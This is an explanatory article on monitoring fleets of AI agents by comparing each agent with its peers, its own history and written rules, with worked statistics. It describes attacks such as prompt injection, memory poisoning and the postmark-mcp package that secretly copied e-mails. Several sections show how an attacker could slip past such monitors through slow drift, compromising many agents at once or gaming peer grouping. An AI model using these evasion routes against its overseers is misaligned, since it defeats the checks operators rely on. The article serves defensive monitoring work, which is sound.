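# Comparing AI agents with their peers to find one that is compromised or drifting

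## What it means to compare an AI agent with its peers

In peer comparison, an organisation that runs many similar AI agents checks each one against the others over the same period and investigates any that behaves differently. Suppose a retailer runs twenty customer-service agents with the same language model, the same written instructions and the same tools for reading tickets, looking up orders and sending e-mail. Agent 14 begins to copy its replies to an unfamiliar address outside the company, while the other nineteen carry on as before. A fault in the model or a bad edit to the shared instructions would probably show up in all twenty, so the retailer has reason to start by looking for something that only agent 14 has.

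### Agents, fleets and baselines

An *AI agent* here is a large language model connected to tools and left to pursue a goal over many steps. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, a paper on reporting security incidents, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) adopt a European Union definition of agents as systems that work with limited human interaction and pursue goals instead of isolated tasks. They argue that because a goal takes many steps, an incident has to be traced through a whole sequence of tool calls and memory accesses, whereas a single question and answer might have been enough for an older system. In their account, a full description of an agent covers its functions and permissions, the state of its memory, its connections to other agents, the data it can reach, and its tools with their versions. Two agents that started out identical can later differ in any of these.

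The retailer's agents form a *fleet*, a set of AI agents that one operator runs, many of them built from the same model, instructions and tools. Each running agent is an *instance*, with its own memory, configuration and inputs. For example, agent 14's memory holds notes from tickets that agent 13 never received. A *peer group* consists of the agents in a fleet that do comparable work and should therefore behave alike. If the retailer added five agents that only issue refunds, those five would make a second group, because it would be normal for them to send more payments than the other agents.

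*Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed format for monitoring agents, defines a peer group more loosely. Sharif posted it as an individual draft with the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body that has not endorsed it. Peers may share a purpose, a deployment, a role or only a software framework. Agents that share only a framework may do quite different work, and comparing them would produce many false alarms.

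A *baseline* is a statistical description of normal behaviour over a stated period. An *own-history baseline* describes how the agent being examined behaved earlier, and a *peer baseline* describes how its peers behave during the period being examined. Both require choosing something to count. For the retailer, the share of outgoing e-mails with a recipient who has no part in the ticket is a better measure than the number of new addresses, since customer-service agents write to new customers all day. Suppose that share is normally about 1 in 100, because agents sometimes copy in a courier, but agent 14's has reached 12 in 100.

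### What can go wrong in one agent

A *compromised agent* is one whose behaviour an attacker has altered. The attacker may hide instructions in text that the agent reads (prompt injection), plant entries in its memory, or tamper with one of its tools. The agent often keeps working. *Agent-Native Applications*, a 2026 paper on software built around agents, warns that a compromised agent may show odd sequences of tool calls or send suspicious messages to other agents while its routine output stays plausible. A reviewer who read only Agent 14's replies to customers might therefore find nothing wrong.

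*Drift* is a sudden or gradual change in an agent's behaviour that nobody ordered. It can happen without an attacker. *MI9* (2025), a framework for governing agents while they run, points out that operators build agents to adapt. Agents pick up new tools and revise their plans, mostly for the better, but the same kind of change can be a sign of compromise. Records can help establish whether anybody ordered a change. Sharif would require a signed record of every deployment change, so that an abrupt shift in behaviour without such a record raises an alarm.

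*Configuration drift* is a difference between an instance's settings, instructions, tools or software versions and those it is meant to have. For example, Agent 14 might have missed last month's update and still be running an old e-mail tool. That may or may not affect what it does, but the retailer can find the difference by comparing files, without watching the agent's behaviour.

*Selective poisoning* means planting false or hostile data in the memory, documents or tools of some agents but not others. Over 60 days, Microsoft (2026) found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies hidden in links such as "Summarize with AI" buttons. Each told the user's AI assistant to remember a company as a trusted source or something similar. Only assistants whose users clicked a link were exposed, so copies of the same product could end up with different memories. Microsoft counted attempts, and their success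 varied by assistant and over time. The assistants also belonged to individual users with different needs, so they are less comparable than twenty agents on one help desk.

### Three references for judging an agent

The retailer can hold agent 14 against its own past, against its peers now, or against a written rule or known-good copy.

Comparing an agent with its own past behaviour shows whether it has changed. *Recursive Governance* (2026) simulates this approach, comparing each of seventeen agents only with its own validated behaviour. The monitor flagged all seven agents with artificial drift and none of the other ten. But the drift measured between 3.3 and 8.3 times the alarm threshold, so the result is weak evidence that the monitor would detect slight or slow changes.

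Real agents can also respond to the same input in subtly or even vastly different ways, according to *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST that lists drift detection among the unsolved problems. One remedy is to measure this variation first. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) proposes using repeated runs to establish the normal range of behaviour, with a threshold beyond which variation counts as unwarranted drift. *MI9* adds that current behaviour should be compared with past behaviour under the same goal, because otherwise every new assignment will look like drift.

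Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* reports a 2026 survey by the security vendor Abnormal AI. Nearly half the respondents rated their organisations not at all effective at establishing and maintaining baselines for normal agent behaviour, while about two in five rated theirs very or extremely effective. These are self-assessments, and the split may reflect different ideas of what a baseline is.

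Comparing an agent with its peers shows whether it behaves like others doing the same work this week, rather than whether it behaves as it did in the past. In December every agent at the retailer copies in more couriers, so all twenty look suspicious when compared with November, but none does when compared with the others. Peers also provide a reference for an instance that started yesterday and has no history, or for one that somebody tampered with before its first ticket. The comparison doesn't help when the whole group has gone wrong in the same way.

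A written rule or known-good copy can be used to check whether an agent is doing what it is meant to do. *A2AS* (2025), a security framework for agents, uses rules called "behaviour certificates". For agents that monitor computer systems, a certificate might allow read-only access to logs, limited writing of files and a fixed list of commands. Rules can also be used to check an agent's behaviour after a run. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) compares completed runs with a profile of intended behaviour, and tested this method on AgentDojo, a benchmark with simulated office, travel, banking and messaging agents. The profile improved detection over most of the operating range, with the largest gains where false alarms were few. To use a known-good copy, the retailer compares agent 14's files with the approved ones, or gives a clean copy the same tickets and compares where the two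 agents send e-mails.

For agent 14, a rule would be the best of the three references. The rule "Send only to addresses on the ticket or on the courier list" would have stopped the first stray copy without any statistics. But somebody has to think of the rule beforehand, and agents are useful largely because they choose steps that nobody specified. Comparing an agent with its peers or its own past behaviour can expose conduct that no rule covers.

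### Stable peers, and four patterns

The comparison so far assumes that the other nineteen agents are *stable peers*, which means that they do comparable work, have no recorded change of their own (such as new instructions on Monday), and vary little on the measures being compared. If the nineteen ranged from 0 to 15 in 100, agent 14's 12 would be unremarkable. The second condition depends on good records, because a fleet with careless records will seem to have had no changes even when it has.

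When an agent has stable peers, the retailer can compare it with both its own history and those peers. The retailer first checks whether each agent has moved, meaning that its measure differs from its own-history baseline by more than the usual variation. It then checks which agents moved together.

| Which agents moved | Where to look first | A harmless cause of the same pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Only agent 14 | Its memory, recent inputs, settings and tools | One large customer who wants copies sent to an accountant |
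| All twenty | The shared model, instructions, tools or data; the season | A planned update |
| A subset with something in common | The thing they have in common, such as a tool version or a document store | An update that has reached only some agents |
| None | No particular place | Nothing is wrong |

The last column is there because the patterns narrow a search but don't prove a cause. *ProvAgent* (2026), an intrusion-detection system in which a language model acts as analyst, instructs the model to compare a suspicious item with the most similar item on record and with benign peers, and to count a mismatch as an anomaly only if the differing behaviour itself looks anomalous. For the retailer, that means finding out who owns the unfamiliar address and whether anyone asked agent 14 to write to it. Help Net Security similarly notes that an alert can show a security team that something changed,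 but that explaining the change takes further information, such as what the agent had been asked to do.

If all twenty of the retailer's agents change at once, that is a *shared change*. Peer comparison alone would miss it because no agent stands out. A shared change can also affect more than one operator. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how outsiders might detect a loss of control over AI, notes that one vendor's agents may work inside hundreds of client organisations, so an anomaly in the underlying agent spreads to all of them. Each client would see its own agents change together and might blame the season.

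A real case close to the retailer's shows how much the pattern depends on circumstances. In September 2025 the security company Koi reported on postmark-mcp, an impostor package that let AI agents send e-mail through the delivery service Postmark. Postmark, which had no part in it, says the package's author built trust over fifteen versions and then, in version 1.0.16, added code that secretly copied e-mails to an outside server. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, gives the same version number. The package's reach is less certain. Koi put downloads at 1,500 a week and guessed that about 300 organisations were affected, while The Hacker News (2025) reported 1,643 downloads in total. None of these figures is a count of the agents that sent mail through the bad version.

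In the retailer's fleet, that package's one added line of code can produce any of the four patterns, depending on how updates spread and where the retailer measures. If only agent 14 has taken the update, one agent moves. If six have, those six move, and they share the tool version. If the retailer updates everything overnight, all twenty move. If it measures from the agents' own records, possibly none will move. Koi stresses that the agent cannot see the hidden copy, because it asks the tool to send an e-mail and the tool reports success. The extra recipient appears in the mail server's log.

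This makes "none moved" the hardest pattern to interpret. The comparison may use the wrong measure, or the planted behaviour may be waiting for a *trigger*, the input or condition that sets it off. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) describes attacks that disturb an agent's reasoning or choice of tools but leave its final answer harmless, so checks on the answer alone miss them. Its catalogue began as an AI-generated list that experts then reviewed, so it is better read as a set of possible attacks than as a record of actual ones. Sharif concedes a similar limit in his own framework, which cannot detect malicious behaviour that always stays within the baseline.

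### What peers are supposed to add

Comparing an agent with its own past can already catch sudden changes, so comparing it with peers is useful mainly for catching slow ones. An attacker might raise agent 14's share of stray e-mails from 1 in 100 to 2, then to 3, over several months. A baseline built from agent 14's own history and updated weekly will absorb each step, until even 12 in 100 counts as normal. Keeping a long record helps, but only as far back as the record goes. Pustozerova and colleagues observe that the EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, and that period may end before anyone recognises a gradual compromise. The other nineteen agents are still at about 1 in 100, so comparing agent 14 with them would show the increase.

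Sharif claims that peer comparison provides "an independent reference resistant to per-Agent poisoning", meaning that tampering with one agent does not alter the reference. The reasoning is reasonable, but the draft offers no measurements to support it, and Sharif kept the sentence unchanged in the August 2026 revision. In the draft's one worked example, a shopping agent that usually makes payments of around $40 suddenly attempts $5,000 payments to a new recipient. The alarm comes from four departures from that agent's own normal behaviour, not from a comparison with peers.

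For the agents to be "independent", three conditions must also hold. Agent 14 must not be able to write to a memory that the others read, or send them messages that change what they do. The attacker must have reached only one agent or a few, because if fifteen of the twenty were poisoned, the five sound agents would look odd. And the twenty must not all depend on the thing the attacker has altered. This last condition is hard to meet, because the agents were chosen as peers for sharing the same model, instructions and e-mail tool.

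## The statistical argument for using peers as the reference

A little algebra shows when peers make a better reference than an agent's own past, and by how much. Suppose the retailer measures how many tool calls each agent makes per ticket, averaged over a day. Write x_it for the figure of agent i on day t, and split it into three parts:

x_it = a_i + c_t + e_it

Here a_i is the agent's usual level, which might always be slightly high for Agent 14 because it gets the longer tickets. The shared change, c_t, moves every agent by the same amount on the same day, as a new model version or a December rush would. The term e_it is noise specific to one agent on one day. A fault adds a further amount to only one agent's x. The retailer observes only x, so it has to find the fault by subtracting as much of the other terms as it can.

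### Subtracting the past, the peers, or both

Subtracting agent 14's average over the past m days from its figure today removes its usual level, a_i, which is in both. The shared change remains because today's c_t differs from that of earlier days. Suppose c and e have standard deviations s_c and s_e, meaning their typical distances from their averages. If each day's values are independent of those on earlier days, the variance of the difference (the square of its standard deviation) is (s_c² + s_e²)(1 + 1/m). A longer history shrinks the 1/m term, but the retailer cannot reduce s_c².

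Subtracting the average of n peers on the same day has the opposite effect. It removes c_t, which is in every agent's figure that day, but leaves the usual levels in. The variance of the difference is (s_a² + s_e²)(1 + 1/n), where s_a is the standard deviation of the usual levels. An agent that has always been busier than its peers will still look unusual, however many peers there are.

The retailer can also do both. It works out how far agent 14 has moved from its own past average, does the same for each peer, and subtracts the peers' average movement from agent 14's. Both a_i and c_t cancel. What remains is noise from four places: agent 14 today (s_e²), agent 14's past (s_e²/m), the peers today (s_e²/n) and the peers' past (s_e²/mn). Those four add up to

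s_e²(1 + 1/m)(1 + 1/n)

Economists call this method difference-in-differences and use it to estimate a policy's effect on the places that adopted it. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of American states that expanded Medicaid, a public health insurance programme. The method takes the change in insurance coverage in the other states as an estimate of how coverage would have changed in the expanding states without the expansion. The paper justifies this step with the same three-part model as above.

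Unlike an economist who knows which states expanded Medicaid and when, the retailer doesn't know which agent has a fault, so it has to treat each one in turn as the suspect and the rest as controls. Roth and colleagues warn that the standard estimates of uncertainty can perform poorly when few units have received the treatment, and the retailer has only one suspect at a time. It would do better to calculate the same difference for many sound agents on many ordinary days and see how widely the results vary.

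### A worked example

Suppose a, c and e have standard deviations of 1, 3 and 1 tool calls per ticket. The retailer keeps 30 days of history, and agent 14 has 19 peers. Overnight, a model update adds 4 calls per ticket to every agent, and a fault adds 4 more to agent 14. The retailer scores each difference by dividing it by its standard deviation on a normal day, and investigates any score above 3.

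| Reference | What is left besides the fault | Standard deviation on a normal day | Agent 14's difference | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own history | Shared change and noise | 3.21 | 8 | 2.5 |
| Peers | Usual level and noise | 1.45 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Both | Noise | 1.04 | 4 | 3.8 |

Only the combined comparison passes the threshold. Agent 14 differs from its own past by 8 calls, but half of that comes from the update, and the whole fleet varies so much from day to day that a change of 8 is unremarkable. Comparing the agent with its peers removes the update's effect and leaves a gap of 4, but this gap is hard to distinguish from the usual differences between agents.

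These scores are averages, and noise will push individual scores up or down. If all three parts follow a bell curve, a fault of this size would exceed the threshold in about 30% of cases when the agent is compared with its own history, 40% with its peers, and 80% with both.

If the update adds 10 calls instead of 4, a sound agent scores 3.1 on average against its own history, so the method in effect flags the whole fleet, although noise will bring some agents back under 3. Agent 14 scores 4.4, but its alarm is one of many. The combined score is still 3.8, because the update's effect cancels out whatever its size. The retailer could reset its baselines after every planned update, but it would then have no history until a new one built up, and it can only reset for changes it knows about. By comparing agents with their peers, it can measure the update's effect on the day it happens.

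### The same problem in factories and software releases

Factories have long had to monitor groups of similar units. A bottling machine may fill through twenty heads at once, and a change in the fluid affects all of them, while a clog affects only one. The classic control chart for such machines, which dates from 1950, plots only the highest and lowest readings among the heads against fixed limits. Epprecht, Barbosa and Simões (2011), in *SPC of multiple stream processes*, explain that these limits have to be wide enough for the variation the heads share, so a fault in one head can go undetected. In their example of four simulated streams, the shared variation is five times the noise. One stream drops by three times the noise, and the classic chart would take a long time to signal the drop.

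Their remedy is to score each stream by its distance from the average of all streams. They credit the idea of splitting a measurement into a shared and an individual part to *Statistical process control of multiple stream processes* (1995). The average includes the suspect stream, so with twenty streams, a shift of 4 in the suspect shows up as 3.8 and lowers each of the other scores by 0.2. This does no harm in practice. After dividing by the appropriate standard deviation, the score is the same as when the suspect is left out, and in their simulations the chance that only the wrong streams would trigger an alarm stayed below 1%.

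The factory model has no a_i, because every head is supposed to pour the same amount. Epprecht and colleagues report an earlier finding that methods of this kind give too many false alarms when streams have different normal levels, and that subtracting each stream's own normal level solves this. Agents are more likely than bottling heads to differ in this way, so the comparison should keep each agent's history. Epprecht and colleagues also suggest correlating two streams over time as a quick check for a shared change worth removing. In the worked example, two agents' daily figures would have a correlation of 0.9.

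Software companies use control groups when they release new versions. *Canarying Releases*, a chapter of Google's handbook for engineers, describes releasing a change to a small part of a service (the canary) and comparing it with the rest (the control). Google calls before-and-after comparisons risky because time is one of the biggest sources of change. A Monday release, for instance, may be compared with a weekend. *Canary Analysis Service* (Davidovič and Beyer, 2018) describes the system that automatically makes canary comparisons at Google for hundreds of thousands of changes a day. *Rapid and robust impact assessment of software changes in large internet-based services* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2015) uses difference-in-differences to separate the effects of a software change from performance shifts that only coincided with it.

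So the method is established in systems that handle huge numbers of short, similar requests. An agent that spends an hour on one complicated ticket produces far fewer figures, and noisier ones. Davidovič and Beyer also point out that their system receives the exact place and time of a change, which makes its task easier than general anomaly detection. The retailer's task is harder because it doesn't have this information beforehand.

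Both fields use a second check to catch changes that affect the whole group. Google warns that canary and control can change together, and recommends absolute measures of service quality alongside the comparison. Epprecht and colleagues recommend a separate chart for the average of all streams. The retailer needs a similar check, because subtracting c_t removes the effect of any fault shared by all twenty agents.

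### Why likeness matters more than number

The number of peers, n, affects the variance only through the factor (1 + 1/n). In the worked example, agent 14's average combined score is 2.8 with one peer, 3.6 with five and 3.8 with nineteen, and it would be 3.9 with an unlimited number. More peers give a better estimate of the shared change, but with about twenty the estimate is already good, and almost all the remaining noise is agent 14's own.

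The factory simulations had similar results. Epprecht and colleagues fixed the false alarm rate for the whole group at about one in 370 periods and measured the time until an alarm after one stream shifted. For a shift of four standard deviations, the average was 2.3 periods with two streams, 1.8 with five and 1.9 with twenty-four. For a shift of two standard deviations, the average rose from about 18 periods with two streams to 32 with twenty-four, because more streams create more chances of a false alarm and the limits must be wider to compensate.

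Using more similar peers can keep raising the score, without the limit that applies to adding more peers. Suppose the retailer enlarges the group to nineteen peers by adding agents that handle somewhat different tickets, and the mismatch doubles the variance of the noise. Agent 14's score falls to 2.7, and even an unlimited number of such peers would bring it only to 2.8. With five close peers, the score is 3.6.

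Release engineers have reached the same conclusion through practice. Spinnaker's *Best practices for configuring canary*, a guide to an open-source release tool, recommends comparing a canary with a fresh copy of the current version rather than with the whole production system, which is the largest group available. The copy should start at the same time as the canary, be the same size, and receive the same type and amount of traffic. For an AI fleet, the equivalent would be to compare agent 14 with the few agents that started when it did and draw tickets from the same queue.

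### When several agents shift together

So far one agent has had the fault. If k of N agents shift together by an amount d, each of them helps to drag the average of the others towards itself. From the point of view of one faulty agent, k − 1 of the other N − 1 have also shifted, so its distance from their mean is only

d(1 − (k − 1)/(N − 1))

If a fault shifts an agent's count by 4 calls, and five of twenty agents are faulty, each faulty agent differs from the mean of the others by 3.2 calls, which gives a score of 3.0. With a sixth faulty agent, the average score drops to 2.8. An attacker who reaches more agents is therefore harder to detect with this method, at least if the agents all change in the same direction.

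The usual protection is to replace the mean with the median, the middle value when the figures are sorted. *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics* (Rousseeuw and Hubert, 2017) compares the two by their breakdown value, the smallest share of the data that someone would have to replace to move an estimate arbitrarily far. Replacing one observation is enough for the mean, while the median has a breakdown value of about 50%. No method can do better, because beyond that point the bad data are the majority.

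The table shows the effect of each choice in the retailer's fleet, after subtracting each agent's history. The figures are average distances in tool calls, and the median figures assume normally distributed noise.

| Agents with the fault, out of 20 | Faulty agent, from the mean of the others | Faulty agent, from the median of the others | Sound agent, from the mean of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
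| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 1.1 |
| 10 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.1 |
| 15 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 3.2 |

The median is clearly better than the mean with five faulty agents, but only slightly better with ten. Its breakdown value of 50% means that faulty agents cannot move it arbitrarily far until they make up half the group. They can still shift it towards the upper end of the sound agents well before then, and that shift matters when the fault is only four times the noise. With fifteen faulty agents, the sound agents stand out instead, and the faulty ones look even more normal against the median than against the mean.

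Contamination also distorts the estimate of normal variation. Rousseeuw and Hubert give the example of five measurements of a length, all close to 6.3, with one misrecorded as 63.1. The bad value raises the mean to 17.65 and the standard deviation from 0.035 to 25.41. Its score, the distance from the mean in standard deviations, is then only 1.79. That is below their cutoff of 2.5, so the error goes undetected, which statisticians call masking. (The reverse, in which bad values make good ones look like outliers, is swamping.) If the median replaces the mean, and the median distance from the median replaces the standard deviation, the same value scores above 1,200. *Automatic Anomaly Detection in the Cloud Via Statistical Learning* (2017) describes using the same pair of measures to deal with anomalies when monitoring cloud services.

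Masking is a particular problem in small groups. If the suspect's own figure is included in both the mean and the standard deviation, its score cannot exceed (N − 1)/√N, no matter how extreme it is. For ten agents that limit is 2.85, so a threshold of 3 would never produce an alarm, and an operator could mistake the lack of alarms for evidence that every agent is fine. The lecture *Robust Statistics, Part 1* (Rousseeuw, 2019) gives an example in which an obvious outlier scores 2.8 by the classical rule and 31 by a robust one.

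Robust measures are less precise than ordinary ones when the data are clean. For the reference level, the loss of precision is negligible here because most of the noise comes from the suspect, not the peers. Using the median of the nineteen peers instead of the mean would lower agent 14's score from 3.83 to about 3.78.

### Counting false alerts

An operator with 1,000 agents and 20 measures for each runs 20,000 tests a day. If each test has an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the operator will get about 20 false alerts a day even when nothing is wrong. The threshold of 3 in the worked example is looser. Under a bell curve, its error rate is 2.7 in 1,000, which gives about 54 false alerts a day.

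These are averages, and the false alerts will often come in clusters, with several for one agent on one day and few on the next, because measures on the same agent tend to move together. For example, an agent that makes more tool calls also takes longer.

To get down to one false alert a day, the operator could raise the threshold to about 4.1, which gives an error rate of 1 in 20,000. Agent 14's fault would then raise an alarm on roughly four days in ten, compared with seven in ten at an error rate of 1 in 1,000. Even the retailer's small fleet needs a higher threshold. By the formula that Epprecht and colleagues use, keeping the false-alarm rate of a single agent for a group of twenty means raising the limit from 3 to about 3.8, even with only one measure.

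Another option is to wait for a second alarm. If the noise is independent from day to day, the chance that the same measure on the same agent gives a false alert two days running is about one in a million, so the operator with 20,000 tests would see that about once every 50 days. Waiting delays detection by at least a day, which is acceptable for slow drift but much less so for an agent that is sending customer data to a stranger.

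Using fewer measures also helps. Google suggests ranking candidate measures by how well they indicate real problems for users and keeping perhaps a dozen at most. In the Canary Analysis Service, a single failed check fails the whole release, so a useless check could block a good release. Davidovič and Beyer explain that the service learns which checks usually fail for a given system and ignores them. They acknowledge that if somebody keeps retrying a bad release, the service eventually treats the bad behaviour as normal.

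Finally, the operator can drop the fixed alarm threshold. *Statistical Fraud Detection* (Bolton and Hand, 2002) recommends treating the result as a suspicion score, ranking all cases by it, and investigating from the top until the budget runs out. It adds that when fraud is rare, most alerts will be false even if the test is accurate. For the retailer, this suggests first deciding how many agents its staff can examine properly in a day.

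### What the argument assumes

Everything above assumes that the agents do comparable tasks, their faults are independent, most of them are sound, and the deviation is larger than the ordinary spread among peers.

Comparable tasks matter because the subtraction only works if a shared change moves every agent by about the same amount. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. It allows the agents' usual levels to differ by any amount. Suppose agent 7 is sound but handles simple tickets, so the update that adds 10 calls for its peers adds only 5 for it. Agent 7 will score −4.8 and set off a false alarm, and adding more peers will not prevent it.

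The retailer can check whether agent 7 moved in step with the others during earlier updates. *COVID-19 Policy Impact Evaluation* (2020), a guide to common mistakes in studies of pandemic policy, treats this as a minimum requirement and notes that checking it takes more than one earlier observation. It also cautions that trends close to a floor or ceiling may reveal little. This is a problem for security, where the most informative measures are often close to zero. If none of the twenty agents ever e-mails a stranger, their trends will be perfectly parallel but won't show how the agents would react to a new model. Roth and colleagues add that tests of earlier trends often fail to detect real differences, so passing one is only mildly reassuring.

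Faults are independent if whatever went wrong with agent 14 did not also happen to its peers or spread to them. A fault that happened to all of them would cancel with c_t, and one that spreads from agent 14 partly cancels. If agent 14 writes notes that the others read, and those notes add 1 call to each of their figures, the gap shrinks from 4 to 3 and the average score falls to 2.9. Google describes a similar effect in ordinary software, where the canary's reply to a user changes the user's next request, which then goes to the control group and alters its behaviour.

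Unless most of the agents are sound, peer comparison flags the wrong ones. An operator can't detect this error from the scores, because fifteen faulty agents and five sound ones produce the same pattern as fifteen sound agents and five faulty ones that have shifted in the opposite direction. To tell the two cases apart, the operator needs a written rule or a known-good copy to compare the agents against.

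The combined comparison also needs a sound history. If agent 14 has had its fault for the full 30 days, the comparison will treat the fault as part of the agent's usual level and cancel it out, much as an updating baseline does with slow drift. The plain comparison with peers would still show the gap, which is a good reason to run both.

A deviation that is small relative to the ordinary spread can take a long time to detect. In simulations by Epprecht and colleagues with twenty streams, a shift of four standard deviations raised an alarm after 1.9 periods on average, a shift of two after about 30, and a shift of one after about 206. For comparison, a process with nothing wrong raised a false alarm after about 385 periods. Averaging five observations per stream in each period cut the wait for a shift of one standard deviation to about 19 periods. A shift of half a standard deviation still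 took 168 periods, which is more than five months for a retailer that checks once a day.

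## How peer groups and baselines for AI agents are built

To use this arithmetic, the retailer needs records of what its agents do, a few figures calculated from those records, and a list of which agents count as peers. What the comparison can find depends heavily on which records, figures and peers the retailer chooses.

### Events to log

Every measure starts from a log of individual actions, such as tool calls or payments. Sharif's AEBA draft gives a typical format, in which each record holds the agent's identifier and host, the time, the type of action, and details such as the tool's name and arguments. Each record also has a running number and a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the previous record, so deleting a record leaves a gap. A separate category of records covers deployments, including new code and changes of model version. The retailer needs these to tell which agents had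 received an update when their behavior changed.

Some records should come from outside the agent. In the postmark-mcp case, only the mail server's log showed the extra recipient.

All the records also have to be collected in one place. Nguyen and colleagues warn that when each agent reports to its own monitoring system, nobody sees patterns that span the fleet. In their example, the monitor for a group of account-management agents reports normal operation while one customer's problem passes through five agents.

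Full logs contain customers' data. Sharif would replace names and addresses with hashes wherever an analyst only needs to match records, and the retailer could still count new recipients from the hashed addresses. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, however, Google's service for monitoring agents requires its users to record the full text of prompts and responses, because a language model later reads them to judge what the agent was doing.

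### Measures to compute

Four measures cover most of what the retailer would want to see. The tool mix is the share of calls that go to each tool. The event rate is the number of actions per minute or per ticket, which rises when an agent gets stuck in a loop or copies a database. Resource use per task, in tokens or computing time, can rise when hidden instructions give the agent extra work. New destinations are addresses, accounts or systems that the agent has never contacted before. The retailer should measure all four relative to the amount of work, since an agent with twice as many tickets will make about twice as many calls.

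The right version of each measure depends on the agent's job. *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, suggests measuring outgoing e-mail and retrievals across customers for a support agent, and commits and executed commands for a coding agent.

A measure can also move the wrong way when an agent is compromised. Sharif's minimum list includes the concentration of payments among recipients, measured by the Herfindahl index, which is the sum of the squared shares. If an agent has made ten payments to each of ten suppliers, the index is 0.100. Its first payment to a thief lowers the index to 0.098, because the money is spread over eleven recipients. The index would rise only once the thief was receiving a large share, whereas a count of new recipients would rise with the first payment.

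The tool mix has a limitation too, because it doesn't include the order or contents of the calls. If agent 14 sends its usual number of e-mails but all of them go to a stranger, the mix stays the same. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) therefore adds two measures, one for changes in the order of calls and one for changes in the values the agent passes to each tool.

### Three ways to choose peers

The simplest way to group agents is by declared role and version. The retailer lists the agents that have the same job, model, instructions and tools. The list is easy to understand, but it may be out of date, and agents with the same label may do different work. NHIMG, a publisher on machine identities, advises grouping identities that do similar work in practice, since service accounts and agents often look alike on paper.

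Companies that monitor people have had the same problem. Lin (2016), in *Who Do I Belong To?*, describes practice at the security vendor Exabeam, where he was chief data scientist. He found that directory fields such as "department" were typically filled in for only 50% to 90% of users, which left the rest without peers, and that nobody reliably updated the fields when people changed jobs. A person may also belong to several groups, and the same action can be normal for the engineering department and for support engineers but unusual for the western US office.

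Microsoft Sentinel, a security monitoring product, ranks peers to handle users who belong to several groups. Microsoft's *Advanced threat detection with User and Entity Behavior Analytics (UEBA)* explains that Sentinel uses each user's security groups and mailing lists to rank their peers, and stores the closest 20. It gives smaller groups more weight using TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to make rare words count more than common ones. In the textbook version, a group's weight is the logarithm of the total number of users divided by the number of members in the group. In a company of 5,000, a mailing list that includes everyone has a weight of 0, a department of 500 has a weight of 2.3, and a project team of five has a weight of 6.9. Two people on the same small team therefore rank as much closer peers than two people who share only a department.

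The retailer could apply this to its agents' permissions and document stores. An order-lookup tool that every agent has would get no weight, while the right to issue refunds, which only five have, would get a lot. But two agents with the same permissions can use them very differently.

Choosing peers that behaved similarly in the past solves that problem. The retailer measures how far apart agents are in their past mix of tools or ticket types and groups those that are close, much as fraud analysts group card accounts by past spending. Splunk, another security vendor, groups devices that behave similarly and puts each device in exactly one group. Lin suggests instead that a user belong to each group to a degree that depends on the user's average distance from its members. He would also discard groups whose members don't resemble one another.

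Grouping agents by their behaviour is circular if the same behaviour is then used to test them. If six agents were using a tampered e-mail tool during the grouping period, they may end up in a group of their own, where each looks normal. An attacker who changes agent 14 slowly can also move it towards peers for which the new behaviour is normal. The retailer can reduce this risk by grouping agents on one kind of measure, such as the tickets they receive, and testing them on another, such as where they send e-mail. It can also set the groups before the period it wants to examine.

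Signed membership also guards against an agent that lies about its group. Agent 14, for example, might claim to be a refund agent so that its large payments seem normal. Under AEBA, a recognised authority signs a list that gives the group's name, purpose, members and period of validity, and can later revoke it. The signature proves who put agent 14 on the list, but not that agent 14 does the same work as the others or that nobody has hijacked it since. Anyone who steals the authority's key can also sign a false list. A retailer that runs all its own agents could get most of the benefit by keeping the list where no agent can write to it. Signatures matter more when agents from several companies work together.

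These methods can be combined, as *ProvAgent* already does with labels and similarity. The retailer could start from declared roles and versions, remove any agent whose behavior did not change with the others' during earlier updates, and protect the resulting list.

### Time windows

A short window catches sudden changes quickly, while a long one is better for rare events. Suppose each agent makes 100 tool calls a day, and one of them is normally an e-mail. If agent 14's rate triples, it will send about three e-mails a day, but a sound agent sends at least three on about one day in twelve. Over two weeks, a sound agent would send about 14 e-mails and agent 14 about 42, which is very unlikely to be chance. The retailer might check event rates by the hour and e-mails over two weeks.

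Very short baselines often miss rare tools. Rath uses an agent group's first 20 interactions as the baseline. If each interaction were one tool call, a tool that accounts for 1% of calls would be absent from about four in five baselines, and its first normal use after that would look new.

According to Microsoft, Sentinel checks whether an action is uncommon for the user over a 10-day window, and whether it is uncommon among the user's peers over 30, 90 or 180 days, depending on the type of activity. A long record of peers helps spot rare actions, but it doesn't show what peers are doing at the same moment. If the retailer gave all its agents a new tool this morning, a 180-day record would make each of them look unusual for using it.

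### Agents with no history

A new agent can borrow its peers' baseline. On agent 21's first day, the retailer compares its figures with the peers' average and the usual spread between agents. As agent 21 builds up a record, the retailer can learn how far it normally sits from the others. In the three-part model of the previous section, a standard estimate of that normal gap after m days is the average gap so far, multiplied by

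m/(m + s_e²/s_a²)

where s_e is the daily noise and s_a the spread of the agents' usual levels. When the two are equal, as in the earlier example, the factor is one half after one day and 90% after nine. The estimate begins with the assumption that agent 21 is like its peers and gradually gives way to its own record.

This is also a danger, because if somebody tampered with agent 21 before its first ticket, the gap is visible on day one, but after nine days the estimate includes most of it as normal behavior. A person should investigate any large gap at the start, before the agent's own record has much weight in the estimate.

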